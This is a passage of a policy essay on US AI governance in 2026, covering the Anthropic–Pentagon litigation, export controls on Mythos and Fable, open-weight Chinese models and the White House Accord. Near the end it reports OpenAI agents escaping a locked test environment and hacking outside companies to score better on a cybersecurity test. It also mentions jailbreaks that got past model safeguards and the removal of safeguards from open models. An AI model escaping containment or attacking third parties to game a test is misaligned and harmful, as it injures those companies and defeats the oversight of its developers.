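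Guillaume Verdon's principles are harder to apply. His hostility to control from above counts against Hegseth, but he also wants to keep AI beyond the control of any single company or government. That counts against both the company, which wanted to set limits on how its model was used, and the Pentagon, which wanted to abolish them. Open weights, the decentralists' usual remedy, would have settled the dispute in the Pentagon's favour, because an army with its own copy of a model can use it however it likes. A decentralist who fears mass surveillance therefore has a reason to value a company that can still refuse to let its model be used for it.

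### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked both the designation and Trump's ban, as Fortune (2026) reported. She said that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could simply stop using Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Michael calling her decision "a disgrace" and claiming it contained dozens of factual errors.

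Lin gave her full ruling in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded the powers Congress had given the defence secretary. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials had first argued that Anthropic could get into its models through a back door after the military had installed them. By August they no longer relied on this argument, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust a company that criticised them in the press.

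On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block uses the Pentagon thought its contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work, while Lin's ruling against the other measures remains in force.

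Katsas's fear could come true without a back door, because a supplier could build a hidden refusal into a later version before delivering it. But any company that sells closed models could do the same. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic in particular rests on the contract dispute, which Anthropic had conducted openly. Henderson has the better argument here, because a company planning sabotage would have little reason to announce its limits and offer to leave.

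Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

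### Mythos and the order that Trump shelved

In April, during its legal fight with the government, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the government badly wanted. The company said it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, in every major operating system and web browser (CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

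This was close to a head start for defenders, which is consistent with Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, but it raised the question of who chooses the defenders. Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, but the White House objected on security grounds. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others were trying to get more agencies access to Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects military networks, was already using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

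Officials soon considered reviewing other companies' models as well. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models. Economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested licensing models as the government licenses medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

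The draft executive order was milder than Hassett's idea. Companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony when technology executives were already on their way. "I don’t want to do anything that’s going to get in the way" of America's lead over China, he told reporters. He had received calls that day from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks had earlier indicated he would not oppose the plan. Sacks then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

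Marc Andreessen's theory that large companies favour rules to keep out small ones explains only part of this. Small companies had little to do with the dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft, but Musk and Zuckerberg, who also run large AI developers, helped to stop it.

The populists in Trump's coalition wanted more than the draft offered. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had asked him that week to require companies to get approval before releasing powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

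### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 and keeping the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pressed for a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

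*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gives security agencies a large role. It gave them 60 days to build a secret test of how well AI models can attack and defend computers. The director of the NSA uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government its model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which officials help choose. The public might wait longer than 30 days, because the order doesn't limit the time between release to those partners and release to everyone else.

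Cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 was a real concession. In the earlier example, an eight-month lead made American models four times as capable as Chinese ones. If Chinese companies release their models without delay, a 90-day wait in America reduces that advantage for customers to about 2.4 times, and a 30-day wait reduces it to about 3.4 times.

Accelerationists who mainly want the United States to be strong lose fairly little from the wait, because American security agencies have the model throughout the review and their own lead stays at eight months. The wait is a greater loss for those who want AI to be widely available, since every new capability reaches the state first, then the companies the state has helped to choose, and finally everyone else.

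### Export controls on two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June. The model was about as capable as Mythos Preview but had strict safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. Only a small number of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, a version without those safeguards (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*).

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, it disabled the models for all its customers. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said the government had given no details of the threat. According to Steptoe, the directive was based on a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Someone had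 used it to make the model point out flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

The ban on licensing in Trump's order did not prevent this, because it applied only to its own section and left other legal powers untouched. Just Security had argued that the courts would quickly stop any permit system without a basis in existing law. The Commerce Department avoided that problem by using its export powers. Its restriction legally applied to foreigners' access, but in practice it removed an American product from the domestic market.

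The restrictions then spread to OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The table shows who could use the new models at each stage.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | A few trusted organisations | The public | Not yet released |
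| After the directive | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved American organisations | No customers | About 20 approved partners |
| 1 July | Approved organisations, with plans to add foreign partners | The public, worldwide | Approved partners |
| 8 July | Approved organisations | The public, worldwide | Cleared for a broad launch |

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June in return for promises from Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the GPT-5.6 launch as evidence that officials were making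 policy for the whole industry, not just continuing their quarrel with Anthropic.

### Sacks's warning and the officials' case

Sacks responded on X that Trump had said a year earlier that America was in a global AI race and would win it by being "pro-innovation". He added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios reported that security evaluations had found Chinese systems already matched the best American ones at cybersecurity, and that no comparable restriction applied to Chinese developers. Both facts support Sacks's argument, because if attackers can already get such tools from China, withholding the American ones mostly hurts the people trying to repair their software.

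Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, made the decentralist case for speed when he argued that AI had advanced so quickly because laboratories constantly overtook one another. But Chatham House notes that delaying a model just before release does not slow work at the frontier, because the laboratory can train its next model while it waits. The more serious effects are lost revenue and fewer users. The June directive, however, could have slowed research directly by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

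The officials' case starts from the same wish to win. Trump's order says that advanced AI makes the country stronger but brings "new national security considerations". It promises to quickly deploy the best and most secure technology against any threat to the country. White House spokesperson Liz Huston defended the policy in June by saying that Trump's goal was "continued American dominance in AI". On this view, a model that can break into most computers is useful for both attack and defense, and the government should have it before anyone else. Officials had reason to see Mythos this way, since Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use it in cyber operations against foreign adversaries.

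Both sides therefore wanted American dominance, but as in the dispute over chips, Sacks meant worldwide use of American products and the security officials meant a lead over rivals. By then the administration was pursuing the first aim with chips and the second with models. It was willing to sell advanced chips to China but was stopping Britain from using Claude. Dean Ball, who wrote the 2025 Action Plan, called this "baffling" in posts that the AI newsletter thezvi reproduced.

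The former acting commerce secretary Cameron Kerry thought the export ban would damage the kind of dominance Sacks wanted for years. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026), he compares the ban's effect with that of Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, which led European governments and companies to look for alternatives to American technology. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the directive ended that access within days. By Kerry's count, 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. If those projects succeed, more countries will hold AI power, which is the opposite of what both Sacks and the security officials wanted.

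Ball conceded that the government's security worries were "100 percent legitimate" but thought officials were probably overreacting. He was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in the outcome, but his distinction is still useful because a real danger does not justify every measure against it. Officials never explained why one jailbreak required them to cut off every foreigner, including close allies and the people who had built the model.

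Andreessen responded with a long satirical post, summarised by Coinlive, in which he exaggerated the cases for and against AI regulation equally and joked that today's regulators would once have banned horse-drawn carriages. His old complaint about rules that stifle start-ups fits the events of June badly, because the government was holding back two of the largest AI companies under a president he had endorsed. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* described the irony more bluntly. "Decel" is the accelerationists' insult for people who want to slow technology down.

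Companies that had funded Trump's campaign against regulation now asked for rules. An executive at one frontier laboratory complained of "a de facto European-style licensing regime", and the Software and Information Industry Association wanted a formal process in place of one-off permissions (The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026)). An adviser to several laboratories said they feared that pressing the White House for clarity might bring more export controls. Their request is less of a reversal than it seems, because even strict published rules let companies plan, which they cannot do when officials decide each case informally.

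### Victory on paper, licensing in practice

CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded from the June order that accelerationists "still rule the roost". It cited the fact that the review was voluntary, that lobbying had cut the period to 30 days, and that Hassett's licensing idea had not been adopted. CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because most of the large developers already let the Commerce Department test their models before release. It saw the delay and softer wording as signs of how much influence technology executives had over the president.

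This account is fair on how the order came about but less convincing on its contents. CSIS itself notes that, apart from the shorter period, the order largely matched the draft Trump had refused to sign. Sacks won the clause against licensing, while the security agencies won a secret test, the right to decide which models the test covers, and a part in choosing who gets early access to them.

The analysis also predates the export controls. Influence over an order's text matters less when officials can act outside it. Access to the White House also did not always favour faster releases. The Next Web reports that the June directive came after Amazon's chief executive warned the treasury secretary about security.

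The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, came to the opposite conclusion after the events of the summer. Its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. The case of Anthropic had shown what could happen to a company that released a model the government disliked. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI for a limited launch, and OpenAI agreed. In July, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" to release the model widely, according to an Axios report that the think tank cites.

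People with very different politics saw the same thing as the Democratic think tank, which has an interest in portraying Trump as a would-be censor. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours faster technological progress, calls the result an involuntary system of approval and says that nobody knew the requirements, including the officials who applied them. Sacks had predicted in May that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing. By the end of June it more or less had, though in a way that his clause did not prevent.

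The main evidence against this reading is that the interruptions were short. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, and OpenAI got clearance 12 days after the limited launch. Both cases came in one month and involved unusually strong hacking abilities, so officials who had not prepared for such models might have been improvising. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in Biden's Commerce Department, partly agreed. He told Politico that the administration had dismissed the risks for so long that it had hired no experts, and that its decisions were "almost vibes-based".

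But improvised controls can leave companies with less protection than a licence would. A licence applicant normally knows the conditions and can challenge a refusal, whereas OpenAI had to wait for permission without knowing the test. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president might have good reason to restrict a model like Mythos, and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions with public disclosure and court review. Those safeguards would address the decentralists' fear of arbitrary power better than Sacks's clause did, but the government would still have a legal power to stop a release, which many accelerationists reject in any form.

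The evidence up to August better supports the Center for American Progress's description. Accelerationists had kept the word "voluntary" in the order but could not get officials to treat the companies' cooperation as optional. Decentralists lost the most, because approval affected competition among users as well as developers. If a start-up was not on the approved list but its larger rival was, the start-up had to defend itself, or build its products, with an older model.

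The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, a month after the White House Accord, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether a company that followed it could share a model with a foreign government. Conner had also written the Center for American Progress analysis, which points out that under secret rules the president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee.

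## Open weights, Chinese models and the White House Accord, July–December 2026

The June export controls worked because Anthropic ran its models on computers it controlled and could switch them off, but nobody can do that to an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. By the summer of 2026 the best open-weight models came from China, and accelerationists who had supported both openness and American dominance found that the two goals conflicted. American start-ups that wanted a cheap model of their own often chose a Chinese one, so keeping Chinese AI out of the American economy meant denying them that option.

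DeepSeek's R1 had raised the same problem in January 2025, and the Action Plan responded by calling for leading American open models, but a year later the United States still had none. Nvidia released its best open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), it scored 47.7 on a widely used index of model quality, while Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 53.9.

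### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched a much stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on the 27th. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks at a time, which makes it far cheaper to run than its size suggests. *Kimi K3*, an analysis in the open-models newsletter Interconnects, put the model third on the same index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

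If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, a lead of six to nine months makes the American model about 2.8 to 4.8 times as capable, while a lead of three to five months makes it only about 1.7 to 2.4 times as capable. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers the remaining difference was not worth paying 10 to 20 times more.

K3 was weaker at cyber tasks, the area that worried American officials most. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that British and American government testers found it significantly below other frontier models at these tasks. Moonshot also ran short of computing power. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it could not serve the demand, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights gets round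 that shortage, since other companies can then run the model on their own chips, many of them in the United States.

The day after the launch, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo performance. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that this was awkward for American defenders of open models, who now sounded like Xi.

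### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". A company that wants its model to repair software could send the teacher several hundred thousand broken programs, save the corrected versions, and train its own model to reproduce them. The student learns methods that the teacher's developer had to discover through expensive trial and error. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is over distilling somebody else's model without permission.

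On 22 July Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but condemned the covert, industrial kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the Americans had no evidence and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

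The dates limit how much Fable can have contributed to K3. The public could use Fable for less than two weeks in June, before the export controls, and for about two weeks from 1 July until K3's launch. That is long enough to improve a nearly finished model but hardly enough to build one. Interconnects attributed at most a small part of K3's quality to distillation from American models. Dean Ball, who had since joined OpenAI, also doubted that distillation explained the model's performance, in a post reproduced on bubbles.town. His opinion carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed that Chinese companies could only copy. Moonshot could still have used Fable late in training or copied earlier American models.

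Whatever its merits, the accusation allowed administration officials who had promised to support open models to act against Chinese companies for theft rather than for publishing their weights.

### How to ban a file

On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the government were again considering what would amount to a ban on Chinese models. Officials had drafted several versions in 2025:

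- The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which requires American companies to get a licence before supplying those on it.
- Security agencies could publish a warning about Chinese models.
- The president could let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department could restrict the models under its powers to protect supply chains.

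Colleagues who worried about harming innovation had stopped all four. But one of them, the former a16z partner Sriram Krishnan, had left the White House by July, and the security officials had gained influence.

Concern about relations with Beijing also held the government back. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reports that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but that the administration had held off to avoid raising tensions.

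The Entity List does little to stop downloads in any case. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already on it, and Americans could still download its models. A listing mainly deters companies, whose lawyers may advise them to avoid a supplier the government distrusts. Criminals and small developers without lawyers will still download the models.

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, blamed the leading closed laboratories. He wrote on X that they were already "a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government to remove their open-source competition. An anonymous source told Axios that these laboratories or their allies had approached the administration every few months with an idea for banning open models. One anonymous source is thin evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI each soon denied wanting a ban or signed a letter against restrictions. But Sacks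 was right that they would gain from a ban, because if K3 disappeared from the American market, many of its users would have to go back to buying from one of them.

The administration's August framework does not restrict open models after their release. Limits on Chinese models were a separate dispute, still under negotiation, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

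### The letter of 24 July

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, responded to the reported plan with his first post on X, which linked to a three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The letter initially had 25 signatories, including a16z, Palantir, Microsoft and Meta. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026), including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

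The signatories begin with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose software now runs most of the internet and much of the American military. They argue that the country's leadership in AI will depend less on one frontier model than on getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms and schools. This is the commercial idea of dominance that Andreessen and Sacks had defended. The signatories then give several reasons why open weights help. The reasons differ in how much they depend on where a model comes from:

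| Argument for open weights | Would a Chinese model serve as well? |
|---|---|
| Start-ups and universities can build on advanced models without training them | Yes, and in July 2026 usually better |
| Rivalry lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI | Yes |
| Customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Yes, if they run the model themselves |
| Defenders get tools as good as the attackers' | Largely, if the model has no hidden flaws |
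| The United States extends its technological leadership | No |

Only the last argument, the one in the letter's title, requires the models to be American. The letter never mentions China, which let companies with different aims sign it, much as vague talk of American strength had kept the coalition together in 2023 and 2024. A business already using Chinese models could read it as a defence of its right to continue, while a defence contractor could read it as a request for better American models.

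The signatories' security argument is sound when attackers can already download a strong Chinese model, because it then makes no sense to leave American defenders with a weaker one. The signatories also point out that closed models can fail or leak in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. These arguments show that defenders need access once a capability has spread, but not that the first developer to build a dangerous capability should publish it.

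They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" that would push innovation abroad. They also defend distillation, saying that targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying. Tom's Hardware noted that the passage on distillation was the only one not about open weights. It appeared two days after Kratsios accused Moonshot.

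### What the signatories stood to gain

Nvidia's interest in open models is the easiest to see. Its biggest customers, the leading laboratories and cloud companies, are trying to depend on it less, and Google and Amazon already design their own AI chips. Companies that download a model and run it themselves don't design chips, so most will buy Nvidia's. Every customer who moves from a closed laboratory to an open model may therefore become Nvidia's customer, even if the model is Chinese. Huang had said earlier in the year that open models produced a quarter of all tokens, the fragments of text that AI systems generate. He later told reporters that American companies should be free to use Chinese models and that fears of hidden back doors were a misconception.

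a16z invests mostly in start-ups for which models are an expensive input and which cannot afford to train at the frontier. Free models lower these companies' costs and protect them from a supplier that might raise its prices or copy their products. Mistral, one of a16z's investments, also signed. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the president of the coding company Replit welcomed Chinese models because they put pressure on prices.

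Palantir's interest is less obvious and has to be inferred from its business. Its defence software relies on other companies' models, and the quarrel over Claude had shown how easily it could lose one. A supplier of open weights cannot withdraw the model or enforce a rule against autonomous weapons. Palantir and its military customers could also run the model on classified networks without the developer's help. These reasons apply to American open models, since the Pentagon is unlikely to accept Chinese ones. Palantir, the leading company of the national-dominance strand, thus had a practical reason to support a decentralist cause, though not necessarily Huang's version of it.

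OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because cheap open models take its customers. Forlini suggests that the company, which had just had to wait for permission to launch GPT-5.6, feared a government that decides which models people may use. If so, OpenAI considered government control a bigger threat than Chinese competition.

These interests explain why the letter omits the question of who will pay to train an American model as good as K3 and then give it away, but they do not refute the letter.

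### Ball's warning

Ball thought accelerationists had misunderstood the open-weight models they were supporting. In a post that Interconnects quotes, he wrote that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist". He argued that laboratories fund their next model with earnings from the current one and with investment based on expected future earnings, and that a free rival reduces both.

Suppose a laboratory sells $30 billion worth of AI a year, spends $15 billion on running it and puts the other $15 billion into training. If a free rival forces it to cut prices by a third and its customers buy the same amount, revenue falls to $20 billion and the training budget to $5 billion. Lower prices would normally increase use, but even if use doubled, revenue would be $40 billion and running costs $30 billion, leaving $10 billion for training, a third less than before.

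Interconnects accepts the mechanism and welcomes the result. It argues that cheaper models spread AI through the economy faster, make power less concentrated in a few laboratories and give society more time to prepare for new capabilities. It also doubts that the effect would be strong enough to stop Anthropic and OpenAI from remaining among the most valuable companies.

The exchange showed that accelerationism covers two aims that can conflict. Someone who wants the most capable AI as soon as possible has reason to protect the frontier laboratories' profits, while someone who wants as many people as possible to use AI has reason to eliminate those profits. When Levie argued in June that laboratories improve by constantly overtaking one another, he assumed that competition served both aims, which is true only while the leaders can earn enough to keep investing.

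Ball's second claim was that if nobody can make money from training models, governments will end up providing AI as a public service, which is how China describes it. He called this "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape". The prediction is partly plausible, because training is expensive and someone has to pay for it. But companies can have private reasons to give models away. Nvidia does so to sell chips, and businesses jointly maintain open-source software because they all need it. A state that publishes weights can shape what the model tells people and can refuse to train another, but it cannot take away the copies people already have. A government that supplied AI only through its own servers would be much closer to the future Ball fears.

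### Anthropic's position

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Dario Amodei explained why in an Anthropic statement on 27 July. He denied ever having wanted to ban open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He argued that American businesses' use of Chinese models does not affect that danger, and that the worst model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army.

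Amodei's second fear is that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models. He thinks open weights may add to this danger because nobody can monitor their use or recall them. But a ban would bind legitimate American companies rather than the criminals and terrorists he fears. He proposes other measures instead: stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

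He also disputes the letter's claim that open models favour defenders. He argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Buterin shares this worry and proposes air filters and early detection, which don't have to be designed for a particular virus. Neither man can yet show how quickly such defences would be adopted.

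The statement is a good argument against the proposed ban, and Amodei made it against his own company's commercial interest. But his third measure would restrict open weights more than he admits. If a closed model fails a safety test, the company can fix it by adding filters or monitoring its users. If users can remove the safeguards from an open model, a strict test would in effect forbid its release. The test would not affect Chinese developers unless Beijing agreed to it. Amodei acknowledges this and hopes that a shared fear of biological weapons could persuade China to take part.

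July's events better support his first measure, since Moonshot evidently had too few chips to serve its customers. That measure also put him at odds with Sacks and Huang, who wanted to sell China more chips.

### The House chairmen and the lesson of Huawei

Security hawks in Congress also moved towards supporting open models, provided they were American. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the administration on 29 July that the United States could keep its lead at the frontier while pursuing a "diffusion strategy" to spread its AI at home and abroad. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing by early September.

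On 20 November two Republicans, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation by the House committees they chair. The title of the announcement, House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), echoes Howard Lutnick's hope in 2025 that Chinese developers would get addicted to American chips. In the report, released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they compare Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

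The chairmen found that Airbnb and DoorDash were already using Chinese models heavily. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with Airbnb's guests and hosts, and that one of them also summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely people use the models.

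The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. Huawei's customers needed its spare parts and software updates. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the chance that data will reach China, and Alibaba cannot switch off Airbnb's copy. But a company that builds its product around Qwen still depends on Alibaba for new versions, and could fall behind if it had to keep using the old one. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, although AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

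The chairmen's best evidence concerns hacking. In September an American laboratory reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars for computing can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

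Both strands can cite these facts. Open weights gave many people access to serious weapons, as Aschenbrenner had warned. Withholding Mythos gave defenders about five months, but after that it mainly restricted people who obeyed the rules. An American ban on Chinese models would not have protected the Korean banks.

According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen's main recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and having companies list the models inside their products. They also want a national effort to build American open-weight models, because no American developer yet matches the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility.

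That last proposal uses the decentralists' remedy to pursue national dominance. If the government funded it, it would also bring the United States closer to Ball's prediction. The chairmen report that Chinese developers survive heavy losses with the help of state funds and subsidised computing, so an American rival may need similar support.

### A thousand employees ask for a brake

While companies were signing the letter on openness, many of their employees signed a different one. On 21 July OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the company had paused training its models. He later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for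 safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, 1,134 employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes their main request, for the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees made the request because, they argued, the laboratories might be close to automating AI research and could not predict how much that would speed up progress.

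The employees asked only for the ability to slow down. Like Buterin's soft pause, this would work only if every serious developer had that ability and others could check that it was being used, because no laboratory wants to stop alone. Open weights make checking harder, because people can continue training a published model without its developer knowing. Checking is still possible for the largest training runs, which need enormous data centres that inspectors could find.

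OpenAI, Google and Meta had therefore signed a letter supporting openness, while senior staff signed one supporting restraint. The two positions are compatible if companies openly release models some way behind the frontier and slow development only at the frontier. But the gap to the frontier was only three to five months, which left little room to do both.

In September Amodei was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, and Trump's supporters treated him as a villain. Trump had no interest in slowing AI development, and on 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expected to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

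### The White House Accord

That same day Trump met the industry's leaders and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the one-page document. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as the companies pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves.

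The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the pact as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local objections. Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Amodei called the Accord "a start", and it leaves room for later laws.

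The administration added deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors can do little without these standards, so they will spend most of the first month deciding what to audit.

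The Accord best serves those who want the United States to win by selling its AI to the world. It lets the largest American developers continue without slowing down, helps them build more data centres, and addresses public alarm about models that hack outside companies. Hawks who care more about the size of the American lead got less, because nothing in the reported terms stops American methods from reaching China or Chinese models from entering the United States.

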